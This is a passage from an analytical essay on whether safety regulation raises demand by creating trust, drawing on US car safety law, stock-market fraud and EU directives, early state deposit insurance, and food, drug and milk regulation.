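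In practice, Savage reports, mainstream US airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. He notes that accidents are so rare that one airline's record is weak evidence of its true risk, and that airlines don't advertise their safety, partly because the subject might put people off flying altogether. Yet in a 1978 study of 30 common risks, commercial flying scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. According to the theory of approval regulation, public rules should raise demand most when people strongly fear a product and can't see its quality. This makes the trust story more plausible for 1926, but the argument is theoretical, since nobody surveyed the passengers of the 1920s.

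### Cars before the 1966 law

Car ownership was widespread in the United States long before there was a federal car safety law. According to the Census Bureau, the country had 8,000 cars in 1900, about 19 for every 100 people by 1930, and 40 for every 100 in 1966, the year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Cars per person grew by about 2.2 percent a year in the decade before the Act and about 2.4 percent a year in the decade after. This small difference is not good evidence that the law increased car ownership, because incomes were rising and a large generation was reaching driving age.

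Before 1966, states had traffic laws, and some required seat belts before the federal government did. Buyers had no federal assurance that a new car was safe, but they still bought about 78 million of the cars registered in 1966. The car market shows that a dangerous technology can reach most of a country without a national safety regulator, whatever effect safety rules have on demand.

The road death rate was also falling for most of this time, from 45 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1910 to about 5 in 1960. People's trust in cars could have risen as driving became safer, without a regulator to vouch for the cars.

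### Did safety sell?

In 1956 Ford promoted a package of safety features under the name Lifeguard and offered seat belts for $9 extra. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), an essay in favour of rewarding firms for safety, recounts that Robert McNamara championed the campaign inside Ford but that it failed to give the company an edge. Henry Ford II, the head of the firm, reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", and "safety doesn't sell" became the industry's motto.

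The claim that Ford's 1956 safety campaign failed rests on a weak comparison. Chevrolet outsold Ford, but nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold that year without the campaign. Buyers also choose a car for its looks, engine and price, and Chevrolet could have been ahead on any of these. The campaign may have won Ford some customers even though Chevrolet sold more cars.

Arbel's counter-example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, let its competitors use the design, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Savage's model allows for both companies. It predicts that two sellers can both profit if one offers more safety at a higher price, because they then compete less on price. This requires buyers to differ enough in how much they value safety, with the most cautious valuing it roughly twice as much as the least cautious. Carmakers should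 find it easier to sell safety than airlines do, because a car buyer can see a seat belt but an airline passenger can't see a maintenance record. Still, Volvo also had a reputation for reliability, and a single case can't establish why a company succeeded.

The dispute matters because the case for the 1966 law depended on it. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), describe the assumption of the time that safety did not sell, so government had to force carmakers to improve. If that was true, buyers put little value on the required features (v was close to zero), and the law must have lowered car sales by raising costs. Anyone who argues that the law grew the car market by making buyers trust cars has to reject Congress's reason for passing it, unless buyers doubted safety claims from carmakers but would have believed the same claims from a government.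 The story of Ford's campaign doesn't test that possibility.

Mashaw and Harfst think the assumption that safety doesn't sell no longer holds, since at least some forms of it now appear to. They also describe a large change in the regulator's role. Until 1974 the new agency often forced carmakers to adopt features that they had no plans for and thought would bring no marketing advantage. After a long quiet period, it began making rules again around the turn of the century, but most of these required technologies that carmakers were already installing or planning to install in large numbers. One was electronic stability control, which helps drivers control a skidding car. Mashaw and Harfst believe such features might have reached nearly every car without the agency, so these later rules mostly followed the market.

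### Peltzman and the death rate

The best-known study of the 1966 law is Peltzman's from 1975, which the economist David Henderson describes on Econlib. The new federal standards required seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman compared road deaths with the number predicted by earlier trends and found no overall reduction. Fewer vehicle occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, which he tentatively attributed to protected drivers driving more "intensely".

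In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. Other researchers had found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among vehicle occupants. Robertson argued that data Peltzman had left out showed that the standards worked, and that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour.

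Economists who accept that drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks still disagree about the size of the effect. Henderson cites later research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. Henderson also cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the US stock car racing series, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost ended serious injuries to drivers while the number of accidents per race rose. Some offsetting behaviour is therefore likely, but in theory it need not cancel the whole benefit, as Peltzman found it did.

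A related claim is that the death rate was already falling and the law changed little. In the Census figures, this depends heavily on the starting year. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by 47 percent between 1946 and 1961, from 9.35 to 4.92, then rose to 5.50 in 1966. After the law, the rate fell 41 percent in ten years, to 3.25 in 1976. Measured from 1966, the law looks very effective. But if the rate had kept falling at its 1946 to 1961 pace, it would have been lower still in 1976, at about 2.6. The largest one-year fall, from 4.20 to 3.60, came in 1974, when an oil shortage and a lower speed limit slowed traffic. Mashaw and Harfst report that the agency's own research attributes much of the long-run decline to factors other than safety technology.

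Neither Peltzman nor Robertson was trying to measure car sales. Whether or not the standards saved lives, they could have reduced sales by making cars more expensive or raised them by reassuring buyers. Peltzman's theory does have an implication for how people use cars. Henderson points out that being able to drive faster at the same risk benefits drivers by saving them time. Drivers who respond this way must believe that the new features work, and a car that feels safer is worth more to them. This is a small piece of indirect evidence for the trust channel, though it comes from the part of Peltzman's study that Robertson attacked hardest.

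### How far the two cases go

The public adopted cars before there were national safety rules, so a risky technology doesn't always need such rules to be adopted. Rules can still help, though, and cars are an imperfect guide to flying. Drivers feel in control of a car, and they could learn to trust it gradually on short trips near home. Airline passengers hand over all control to a stranger, which is part of the reason people dread flying. The growth of the car market without a regulator therefore doesn't prove that air travel would have grown as fast without one.

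I think that mail money, beacons and the DC-3 probably account for most of aviation's growth before 1940, and that licences and certificates helped mainly by making airlines acceptable to insurers and investors. The evidence for how licences and certificates helped is thin, because it rests on what the industry asked for in 1925 and not on any measured response. Passengers' trust may have mattered more after 1938, once the accident record gave them a reason for it, but the safer record arrived together with a better aeroplane and a recovering economy.

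Aviation grew enormously under strict safety rules, so such rules do not necessarily prevent a market from growing. They may still have slowed its growth somewhat. If a rule had reduced passenger numbers by a tenth, the effect would be impossible to see in the data, because those numbers multiplied by five hundred between 1926 and 1940.

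## Banks and stock markets: what official protection did to demand

Financial protections have often arrived more unevenly than the US aviation law of 1926, which covered the whole country at once. In the early twentieth century, some US states guaranteed deposits at one kind of bank but not at another in the same towns. A century later, European countries brought in the same stock market rules at different dates. A bank deposit in 1915 was much the same product as in 1905, so no product improvement like the DC-3 confuses the comparison.

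Finance is an imperfect stand-in for a technology, though. Airline passengers can tell whether they reached their destination, but someone who buys a share gets only a claim on money that may never arrive. Trust is a large part of the product, so finance probably shows the trust channel at close to its strongest. Diversion is also a bigger worry than it is for cars or robots, because a new deposit in one bank often comes out of another, and a household that buys shares usually holds less cash. And some financial protections pay customers back when things go wrong, which rules on aircraft or software seldom do.

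### Who stays out of the stock market

*Trusting the Stock Market* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2008) compares buying shares to joining a three-card game in the street. Most people won't play even after watching many rounds, because past rounds are no help if the dealer cheats.

In their model, an investor believes there is a probability p of losing everything to a cheat, such as a manager who steals the proceeds or a broker who runs off with the money. If nobody cheats, each dollar in shares grows on average to r, while a dollar in a safe asset grows to f. The investor buys shares only if

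(1 − p) × r > f

US shares returned about 12 percent a year after the Second World War and government bonds about 5 percent. At those returns, anyone who puts the chance of being cheated above 6.25 percent should own no shares. Smaller doubts also matter when investing has a fixed cost. A person who sees a 2 percent chance of being cheated needs about five times as much wealth as someone who sees none before buying shares is worthwhile.

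Suppose a new law cuts everyone's estimate of p by 40 percent. Someone whose estimate was 8 percent lowers it to 4.8 percent and buys shares for the first time. Someone at 20 percent drops to 12 percent and stays out. Someone at 2 percent already owned shares and may buy a few more. As in the earlier example of a product with good and bad units, the rule brings in the most new customers from among people who moderately distrusted the market.

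Guiso and colleagues tested whether trust matters in practice using a 2003 survey in which 1,943 Dutch households said whether most people can be trusted or whether "you have to be very careful in dealing with people". The trusting households were more likely to own shares, by a margin equal to half the average ownership rate. Those that owned shares put 3.4 percentage points more of their wealth into them than other shareholders did. A similar pattern appeared among customers of a large Italian bank who rated their confidence in the bank as a broker, and in comparisons between countries.

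Guiso and colleagues found that trust still had an effect after they accounted for caution, which they measured by asking how much people would pay for a lottery ticket. They also counted how many companies each household invested in. Cautious people should spread their money over more companies, while distrustful people should invest in fewer if each purchase has a cost. If trusting people were simply less cautious, they should invest in fewer companies, but trusting Dutch households invested in more.

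Distrust also helps explain why many rich people own no shares even though they can easily afford the fixed costs. Distrust of other people was almost as common in the richest quarter of the Dutch households (62 percent) as in the poorest (66 percent). In a more recent survey reported in SUERF's *Why do euro area consumers not invest in stocks*, poorer people who don't invest mostly say they lack the money, while richer ones mention risk and limited trust in markets.

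This evidence is all correlational. Trusting people may live in places with honest companies and good courts, which would make shares a better buy for everyone there. Even if trust is the cause, the survey asked about trust in people in general, which Guiso and colleagues think comes partly from upbringing and local history. A securities law may not change that kind of trust much.

### What households do after a fraud

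Giannetti and Wang (2015), in *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation*, come closer to a causal answer by studying events that damage trust. They linked a long-running household survey to 704 cases that US federal authorities brought against companies for financial misreporting between 1980 and 2009. They measured each household's exposure by the number of frauds revealed in its state over the previous four years, relative to the number of listed companies there, because people hear more about scandals at local firms. After frauds came to light in a state, fewer of its households owned shares.

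Frauds tend to surface as the economy turns down, however, and people sell shares in a downturn anyway. The collapse in 2002 of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US auditing firms, helps separate the two effects. All its clients had to hire new auditors, who had every reason to expose old problems, so states with many Andersen clients learned of more frauds. Among households that owned shares, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between states) in fraud revelations from this source raised the probability of leaving the stock market by 7 percentage points. Giannetti and Wang did not find a consistent fall in the proportion of wealth that households kept in shares, and suggest that some people left the market while others did not react. The estimate would be misleading if Andersen's collapse also damaged the economies of the states where its clients were concentrated.

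A second test avoids that problem by comparing people in the same state in the same year, who may have lived through different scandals because of their age or where they lived before. Households with one standard deviation more lifetime exposure to scandals were 4 percent less likely than average to own shares, and kept almost 10 percent less of their wealth in them.

Several details point to lost trust as the reason. Households that had never owned shares in a fraudulent firm sold too, so their own losses can't explain the selling. They also sold shares in firms from other states and unrelated industries. In surveys, confidence in big business and banks fell in the states with the most fraud. Few other studies of regulation and demand directly measure what buyers believed.

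These reactions seem to last longer than airline passengers' reactions to the DC-10 crash, perhaps because regulators can ground a faulty aircraft but have no equivalent remedy for dishonest managers.

The study also complicates the case for strict rules, because every fraud in its sample was a federal enforcement case. A regulator that catches cheats also publicises cheating that people had not known about, which can drive customers away, at least for some years. A regulator could avoid this effect by deterring the frauds, but also, for a while, by never looking for them.

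### Europe's stock market rules

Giannetti and Wang show that losing trust reduces demand, but it doesn't follow that a rule can raise demand by creating trust. Christensen, Maffett and Vollon tested whether one can in a 2019 study of two EU directives, summarised by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The Market Abuse Directive banned insider trading and market manipulation, and the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) strengthened protections for customers of financial firms. Each government had to write the directives into national law, and the 31 states concerned (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) did so at different times.

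The study covers 2000 to 2013, and its main analysis uses 22 states because others had incomplete accounts. It measures the proportion of households' liquid assets, such as cash, current accounts and investment funds, that was held directly in listed shares. This proportion rose by 12 percent after the Market Abuse Directive and by a further 5 percent after MiFID. These are relative changes in the proportion, not in the number of shareholders. If households' total liquid assets had stayed the same, an average holding of €1,000 in shares would have risen to €1,120 after the first directive.

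Households also bought more shares when *other* countries adopted the rules, presumably because foreign shares looked safer. The estimated spillover was far larger for Latvia, with its tiny stock market, than for the United Kingdom, partly because the measure gives foreign rules more weight where the home market is small. Mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors, also increased their investment in another EU country by 13 percent when that country adopted the directives.

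Household share ownership increased more in countries where people trusted one another less. Of the three competing views, only the view that safety rules create markets predicts this.

### How far to believe the European result

The comparison group consists of countries that had not yet adopted the rules. Every country eventually adopted them, so the problem that Goodman-Bacon described probably applies, and the estimate is too low if trust builds up slowly. Spillovers also lower the estimate, because households in the comparison countries bought more shares as their neighbours adopted the rules. With only 22 countries, chance is also a concern, but very few randomly assigned adoption dates produced an effect as large as the real one.

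The adoption dates are the part of the design most open to question. The EU set the content of the rules and the deadline, so no country passed them simply because its own households were rushing into shares, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But each government chose how quickly to act. A government that wanted to attract investors might have acted early and also encouraged share ownership in other ways, and a government in political trouble might have been late for reasons that also kept its people out of the market. Eight of the 22 countries joined the EU during these years, when much else about their economies was changing, though the results were consistent without them. Most countries brought in MiFID around the end of 2007, just as the financial crisis was starting, so the estimate for MiFID is less reliable than the one for the Market Abuse Directive.

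Rising share prices are an obvious alternative explanation, because they increase the value of a household's shares even if it buys no more. The researchers adjusted for the returns on each country's household portfolio and found no unusual rise in prices around the adoption dates. They also adjusted for national income, unemployment, dividend taxes and two other EU directives on company disclosure. Adjusting for how easily shares could be traded made little difference, which suggests that the new demand did not come only from a better-functioning market.

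Diversion is harder to rule out. Investment funds count in the total but not as directly held shares, so a household that sold a fund and bought shares in the same companies directly would raise the measure without putting more money into the stock market. The extra investment from foreign mutual funds may also have been diverted from countries that had not yet adopted the rules.

Nobody measured trust before and after the directives. The evidence that they worked through trust is that their effect was larger in low-trust countries, but the trust survey dates from 2008 to 2010, when most countries already had the Market Abuse Directive. General trust changes slowly, so the ranking of countries is probably still right. The researchers also checked whether households could have known about the rules, and found more than 15,000 news articles mentioning MiFID, about 1,200 mentioning the Market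 Abuse Directive by name, and a visible peak in Google searches around adoption. Yet the Market Abuse Directive, with less coverage, had more than twice the effect. Journalists may have described it without using its name, or households may have reacted to something other than news of the law.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz, in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, studied EU directives on market abuse and transparency and found a different pattern. Shares became easier to trade after adoption, but the gains were larger in countries that implemented the rules strictly and already had strict securities regulation. Both results can be true, because professional investors do much of the trading in shares and can tell whether a regulator is serious, while ordinary households may respond to the announcement that someone is in charge. By the end of 2009, only nine of the 22 countries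 in the household study had taken any enforcement action under the Market Abuse Directive. If households increased their holdings mostly because they were promised protection, the rise in demand is weak evidence that the markets had become more honest.

### Insured and uninsured banks in the same towns

Deposit insurance in the United States provides a longer record of how people respond to an official promise. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws creating funds to repay depositors when a member bank failed. Each member paid in a small fraction of its deposits, and the state did not guarantee the fund. The Supreme Court ruled that national banks, which hold a federal charter, could not join. A saver in a Nebraska town could therefore choose between an insured state bank and an uninsured national one.

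The states did not adopt deposit insurance at random. Small rural banks campaigned for it because they had the most to gain, and large city banks fought it because they did not want to pay for other banks' risky farm loans. Mississippi and Washington seem to have acted in haste after bank failures. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski 2016, final version 2019) leaves those two out and compares the other six with neighbouring states that had no insurance. Several of the neighbours, including Colorado, Minnesota and Missouri, had narrowly rejected it.

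Their design adds a step to difference-in-differences. They first subtract the change at national banks from the change at insured banks in the same state, which removes the effect of anything that helped all local banks, such as a good harvest. They then subtract the gap that opened between state and national banks in places without insurance, which removes the effect of anything that favoured state banks in general, such as their greater freedom to lend against land. The most detailed estimates use the accounts of about 9,000 state and 1,900 national banks, and the insured ones are in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

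Before 1908, deposits in the states that later adopted insurance grew in line with those in other states. Calomiris and Jaremski also had a natural placebo test in Nebraska and South Dakota, which both passed insurance laws in 1909 that never took effect and replaced them with working laws that began in 1911 and 1916. Deposits at state banks there pulled sharply ahead of those at national banks only after insurance started. So neither local support for the 1909 laws nor the expectation of insurance was enough to shift deposits.

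The table shows the estimated effects up to 1920.

| Banks | Deposits | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Insured state banks | +15.6% | +25.2% |
| State banks in places without insurance | −1.4% | +6.8% |
| National banks in states with insurance | −13.8% | −6.5% |

### Did the market grow?

Most of the deposits that insured banks gained came from neighbouring national banks. The average national bank lost about $23,000 and the average insured bank gained about $10,600. The region had just under three state banks for every national bank, so the losses amount to roughly three quarters of the gains. Simply comparing insured banks with national banks in the same state would have shown a gap of about 29 percent, nearly twice the insured banks' actual gain, because that comparison counts transferred deposits twice, as in the robot example.

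Deposit insurance raised total deposits across whole states by an estimated 9 percent, with a range of uncertainty from about zero to 20 percent. In the four states that adopted insurance first, deposits grew by 42 percent between 1908 and 1914, compared with 39 percent in neighbouring states. Growth in the two groups diverged only after 1914, when the First World War nearly doubled crop prices. Over the next five years, deposits grew by 139 percent in the four states and 90 percent in the others.

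Total lending did rise by about 12 percent, a statistically significant increase. Insurance therefore expanded lending, even if it mostly moved deposits between banks. Farmers and landowners borrowed more than they otherwise would have, against land whose value depended on wartime prices.

Small insured banks gained about 17 percent more deposits than larger insured ones, and recently founded banks may also have gained more than older ones. This fits the prediction that unknown sellers gain most. The insurance funds partly replaced private assurance.

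### Assurance that raises demand without raising safety

Depositors without insurance watched their banks. Uninsured state banks lost deposits when they lent out too large a share of their assets or had taken over a lot of property from borrowers who failed to repay, and they gained deposits when they had plenty of capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first). At insured banks, Calomiris and Jaremski found that these factors had almost no effect on where people put their money, though capital still mattered a little.

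In a hypothetical example, one bank is perfectly safe and pays 3 percent interest. Another has a 4 percent chance of failing within the year, in which case depositors lose half their money. Without insurance, the risky bank has to pay about 5.2 percent to match the safe bank's average return. Once people believe that a fund will repay them, 3.5 percent is enough to win customers from the safe bank. The risky bank then attracts more deposits at a lower interest rate and has less reason to become safer.

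The insured banks' cash fell by 3.5 percent of assets and their capital by 2.6 percent of assets, compared with what the other banks' behaviour would predict. The changes were largest in counties whose crops had risen most in price, where the banks were in effect betting that wartime prices would last. State laws set minimum levels of cash and capital, but these were often too low to prevent failure.

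Kansas let its state banks choose whether to join its deposit insurance scheme, and at least 35 percent stayed out. Those that stayed out had more capital for their size, and the gap widened over time. Stronger banks had little reason to join, because their payments would cover the losses of weaker ones. Insurance changed the behaviour of member banks less in Kansas than in the states that made it compulsory.

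The state deposit funds raised confidence by promising to cover losses and did much less to make banks careful, whereas the veto in Carpenter's model forces sellers to produce evidence. Demand rose in a similar way, so an observer can't tell from a rise in demand which kind of protection produced it.

### After 1920

Crop prices collapsed after 1920 and borrowers could not repay. The insurance funds were small, and a few bank failures were enough to drain them. Some funds issued IOUs against the banks' future payments. Sound banks avoided the growing bills by switching to a national charter, which left the funds with fewer and weaker members. All the systems stopped paying during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every state except Texas. The insured banks' advantage in deposits, which was large in 1919, was gone by 1922, and by 1926 they had fewer deposits than they would have had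 without insurance.

Studies disagree on whether insurance made banks riskier. Felipe Aldunate's *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures* (2019) used a similar triple comparison and also found that insured banks attracted more deposits at lower cost, but it found no overall effect on risk-taking or the rate of bank failures. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that an earlier version of the study used only three pairs of states and only one year before and after each law, mostly during the wartime boom. They also acknowledge that Chung and Richardson found no general link between insurance and bank closures, although closures caused by mismanagement rose unusually sharply. Insurance may have prevented some panics while encouraging some reckless lending, leaving the total number of closures little changed for much of the period.

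Nobody disputes that depositors moved towards the insured banks, or that the funds failed. The lower funding costs that Aldunate reports also support the trust channel. Savers who accept less interest are in effect paying more for the same account, yet deposits at the insured banks still rose.

People still wanted official guarantees after the collapse. Calomiris and Jaremski report in a separate survey that all eight state systems had disappeared by around 1930, and that Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after their failure.

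## Food, drugs and licensed trades: what happened to consumption

Someone who bought adulterated lard in 1895 might never have known it, whereas a saver in the 1920s soon learned that their bank had failed. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge its quality by using it, and a credence good if they can't judge it even then. The same food can be both, because anyone can taste whether lard is rancid but few people can tell what is in it. In a history of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law explains that brands can police the quality of experience goods but not credence goods. A congressman drew the same distinction in 1885, saying that a man who buys a shoe with a paper sole discovers the fraud by wearing it, but that detecting fraud in his food takes a scientist.

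Food, medicines and professional services should be good cases for the view that safety rules create markets. Carpenter's critical test is whether consumption expands or contracts after a rule on entry or quality, but very few researchers have applied it to these markets. Most have instead studied why the laws passed or whether people became healthier.

### How food became hard to judge

In the late nineteenth century, Americans increasingly bought food from strangers. Refrigerated rail cars let packers in Chicago and St. Louis slaughter cattle there and ship the carcasses east as "dressed beef". Oleomargarine, which a French chemist invented in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter, reached the US in the early 1870s. Manufacturers could stretch maple syrup with glucose and hide decay with preservatives. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, cite a 1902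 Senate survey that found such adulteration reasonably common. Sellers watered milk, mixed margarine into butter and added cottonseed oil to "pure leaf lard".

Most of this adulteration cheated people without poisoning them. Law and Libecap report little evidence of widespread poisoning from dressed beef or canned food, and doctors disagreed about whether the preservatives were harmful. But the makers of older products stood to gain by frightening shoppers. Dairy farmers called oleomargarine "the greasy counterfeit", and local butchers said that dressed beef was unsafe. Distillers of straight whiskey attacked the rectifiers, who blended whiskeys and added flavourings. The Cato Institute estimates that rectified whiskey made up 50 to 90 percent of the whiskey sold in the US at the time.

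Some laws required accurate labels, while others only handicapped one product. Various states made producers colour margarine differently from butter, or banned it from restaurants and boarding houses. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound and charged each retailer $48 a year. Together, the tax and fee came to 6.8 cents a pound for a grocer who sold 1,000 pounds a year and about 2.5 cents for one who sold 10,000.

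### A label and a tax

An invented example shows why the kind of law matters. Pure maple syrup costs $1 a can to make, a glucose mixture that tastes the same costs 60 cents, and both sell at cost. Without labels, nobody can sell pure syrup, because shoppers know that a seller could fill a $1 can with the mixture and keep the extra 40 cents.

Ten shoppers each want one can. Four would pay $1.20 for pure syrup but only 50 cents for the mixture. The other six would pay 70 cents for the mixture, and three of them would pay $1.05 for pure syrup while the other three would pay 90 cents. Each shopper buys the can priced further below what they would pay for it.

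| Law | Pure syrup | Mixture | Total cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Accurate labels, at no cost | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Accurate labels, costing 15 cents a can | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Free labels and a 20-cent tax on the mixture | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Free labels let shoppers buy whichever of the two products they want. The tax helps the makers of pure syrup most, but three shoppers who would have bought the labelled mixture buy nothing. Sales of pure syrup rise under all three laws, even the one that shrinks the market by a third. Higher sales of one protected food therefore don't show that buyers trusted food more. Testing that also requires sales of the cheaper substitutes and the prices of both.

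### The state pure food laws

Many US states passed general pure food laws between 1880 and 1900. In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, Law (2003) asked whether these laws were rent-seeking by traditional producers who wanted to keep out substitutes, or whether they met a real need for information. Prices and quantities can help distinguish the two explanations. Buyers of the cheap version should have been worse off if the laws worked like the tax on syrup, whereas people should have bought more if the laws worked like cheap labels.

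Law used state data on food prices and consumption and concluded that the information explanation fitted better than rent-seeking. He also found that states with more traditional food manufacturers and more concerned consumers were more likely to regulate. The link with traditional manufacturers doesn't prove rent-seeking, because an honest syrup maker also gains from accurate labels.

Carpenter and colleagues cite this study by Law as evidence that state regulation was associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods. They describe its method as panel regression, which follows the same places over several years. Law's own summaries are more cautious. In his abstract he addresses only why states passed the laws, and in a later survey, *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law 2024), he writes that the price and consumption data fit the information explanation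 better than rival explanations. He gives no figure for an increase in consumption in either summary.

The study was designed to explain why states passed the laws, and its explanation calls for caution about the consumption result. Law argues that states regulated because people in growing cities were buying more manufactured food from sellers they didn't know. If so, consumption of that food would have been rising fastest where legislators were most likely to act, and would have kept rising after the law even if the law had no effect. This is reverse causation, as in the North's robot boom, and following the same states over time does not remove it.

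Railways also make it hard to isolate the effect of food laws on sales. The US had 55,000 miles of track in 1870 and more than 160,000 by 1890, and each new line brought more packaged food at lower prices. In the same years, Swift and Heinz were building national brands, partly to reassure shoppers about quality, and grocery chains such as A&P were spreading. Good rail connections could have given a state more brands, higher sales and an earlier food law.

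The staggered dates don't remove these problems. A 2003 study may also have the bias that Goodman-Bacon later described, which would understate the effect if trust in labelled food built up slowly.

Carpenter and colleagues also concede that these laws were not approval regulation, because producers did not have to get each food approved before selling it. Some states did test additives and retail foods in laboratories, so the laws could have increased trust, but they are at best indirect evidence that a regulator's veto does so. The association modestly supports the idea that regulation increases consumption by increasing trust, but many other factors were also increasing the consumption of manufactured food at the time.

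### Why the backers of the 1906 Act were disappointed

The federal Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs. Law and Libecap tested three explanations for it: that it corrected a market failure, that businesses wanted to hamper their rivals, and that officials and journalists stirred up fear for their own benefit. They found some support for all three. Congress had considered several bills since the 1890s, but the interest groups could not agree. Public anger ended the deadlock after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the filth of the Chicago stockyards, and magazines ran exposés of quack medicines.

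An earlier paper, *Corruption and Reform?* (Libecap and Law 2003), found that corrupt courts and corrupt state regulators were not a major reason for the Act. Glaeser and Shleifer's theory is that regulators replaced courts that rich firms could subvert, so this finding counts against applying the theory to the Act.

The groups that had campaigned for the Act did not gain as they had expected, because they could not control the agency that enforced it or the courts that interpreted it. Medicines are the clearest case. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure, because they were matters of opinion. Congress amended the law the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. According to Law, makers of patent medicines, the heavily advertised remedies of the day, escaped effective federal control until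 1938.

The patent medicine trade fits poorly with the theory that buyers abandon a market when they can't judge quality. Customers had little reliable assurance about these products, yet the trade stayed strong enough to block tighter laws for years. Buyers probably trusted the remedies too much. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid drug containing a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress then required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. If customers had never suspected the danger, that rule may have saved lives without raising sales.

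Food officials had more success. They helped manufacturers improve canned goods, poultry products and colourings. Under a 1934 amendment, Gulf coast shrimp packed under federal supervision carried a label saying so. The label can raise demand only if shoppers believe it, so comparing sales of labelled and unlabelled shrimp would be a good test of the trust channel.

The effect of the 1906 Act on total food consumption is much harder to estimate. The Act applied nationwide, as the aviation law of 1926 did, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it. They could instead compare states that already had strong food laws with states that had none, since the Act should have changed less in the former. The scandal that produced the Act also complicates before-and-after comparisons. If readers of *The Jungle* stopped buying canned meat in the spring of 1906 and started again a year later,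 the law's estimated effect would include a recovery that might have happened anyway.

### Meat inspection and foreign buyers

Backers of the 1891 Meat Inspection Act expected opposite results. Cattlemen and eastern butchers hoped inspection would slow the trade in dressed beef. The big Chicago packers, whom the butchers wanted to hold back, also supported the Act. Law and Libecap attribute the packers' support to exports, because official inspection of cattle and hogs helped create foreign markets for their meat.

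Sales of dressed beef already rivaled those of locally slaughtered meat in New York and Boston in the 1880s, before the federal law. Many Americans were evidently willing to buy it without federal inspection, so the law had less room to increase trust at home. Foreign buyers were farther away and knew less about the packers, and their governments could ask for an official certificate before admitting American meat. In that case, inspection would have raised exports by securing permission to sell, even if the people eating the meat had never heard of the inspectors.

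The packers' support shows that they expected inspection to be worth more to them abroad than it would cost, but not how much of the later export trade was due to inspection. Refrigerated transport let packers sell fresh meat much further from the slaughterhouse, and would have increased exports of any meat that foreign governments would admit. A convincing study would compare destinations that demanded inspection with those that didn't, over the same years and for the same kinds of meat.

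Private assurance did not work well enough in meatpacking, even though packers also had valuable brands and factories to protect. The major packers frequently sold diseased meat, according to Olmstead and Rhode's history of the federal Bureau of Animal Industry, which Law summarises. Customers rarely traced an illness back to the packer because the link between animal disease and human illness was poorly understood. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost. This is strong evidence that the Bureau did a lot of good, but it doesn't measure how much meat people bought.

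### Cleaner milk, fewer quarts

Some of the best evidence on health comes from city milk inspection. Dairymen often watered milk, then restored its look and taste with caramel, dyes, salt and sugar. Inspectors took samples, checked that milk solids reached a minimum, typically 12 percent, and poured out substandard milk. In *Minimum quality standards and the health of consumers*, Rees describes how he and three co-authors studied 35 US cities between 1880 and 1910, when cities started inspecting at different dates.

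Deaths from waterborne and foodborne diseases such as typhoid and diarrhoea were 12 percent lower five years after inspections began, and 19 percent lower after ten years or more. The researchers found little evidence that inspections reduced infant mortality, the benefit reformers had talked about most. New York's death rate had begun to fall well before the city hired any inspectors, although one doctor there credited inspection with 3,673 fewer child deaths in 1883 than in 1882.

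To check whether families had started boiling their milk, Rees and his co-authors looked at diphtheria, which can spread through raw milk but not water. Heating kills the bacteria, so boiling would have reduced diphtheria deaths. Inspections had no detectable effect on those deaths, which makes boiling an unlikely explanation. The study's estimate of the benefit is probably too small, because it used two-way fixed effects and the benefit seems to have grown over time. Cities were also improving their water and sewers at the time, and the estimate could include some of the effect of that work, although the researchers controlled for other public health measures.

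The study measured deaths, not how much milk people drank. Even good sales records could mislead. A dairy that adds 100 quarts of water to 1,000 quarts of milk sells 1,100 quarts. Once inspectors stop the practice, it sells 1,000, and recorded consumption falls by 9 percent although nobody is drinking less milk. Stricter labelling could similarly distort the figures for butter, since some of what shops had sold as butter was margarine.

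Prices could also have risen. Rees notes that minimum standards can in theory price poor customers out of a market. If that happened with milk, the poorest families would have drunk less of it while families who could still afford it became healthier.

### Removing drugs that didn't work

The 1962 drug amendments required proof that new drugs worked, but many older drugs were already on sale, and the government had checked those at most for safety. In the Drug Efficacy Study of the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Food and Drug Administration took products off the market that controlled studies hadn't shown to work.

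Carpenter and colleagues recognised the review as an unusually good test of the trust channel. Peltzman's study of the 1962 law had to estimate the value of new drugs that never appeared, but in the review the regulator removed some existing drugs and left others on the market. Doctors should have been able to prescribe the remaining drugs with more confidence. In 2009 Carpenter and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis for a study then in progress, so it isn't evidence that the review increased the use of medicine.

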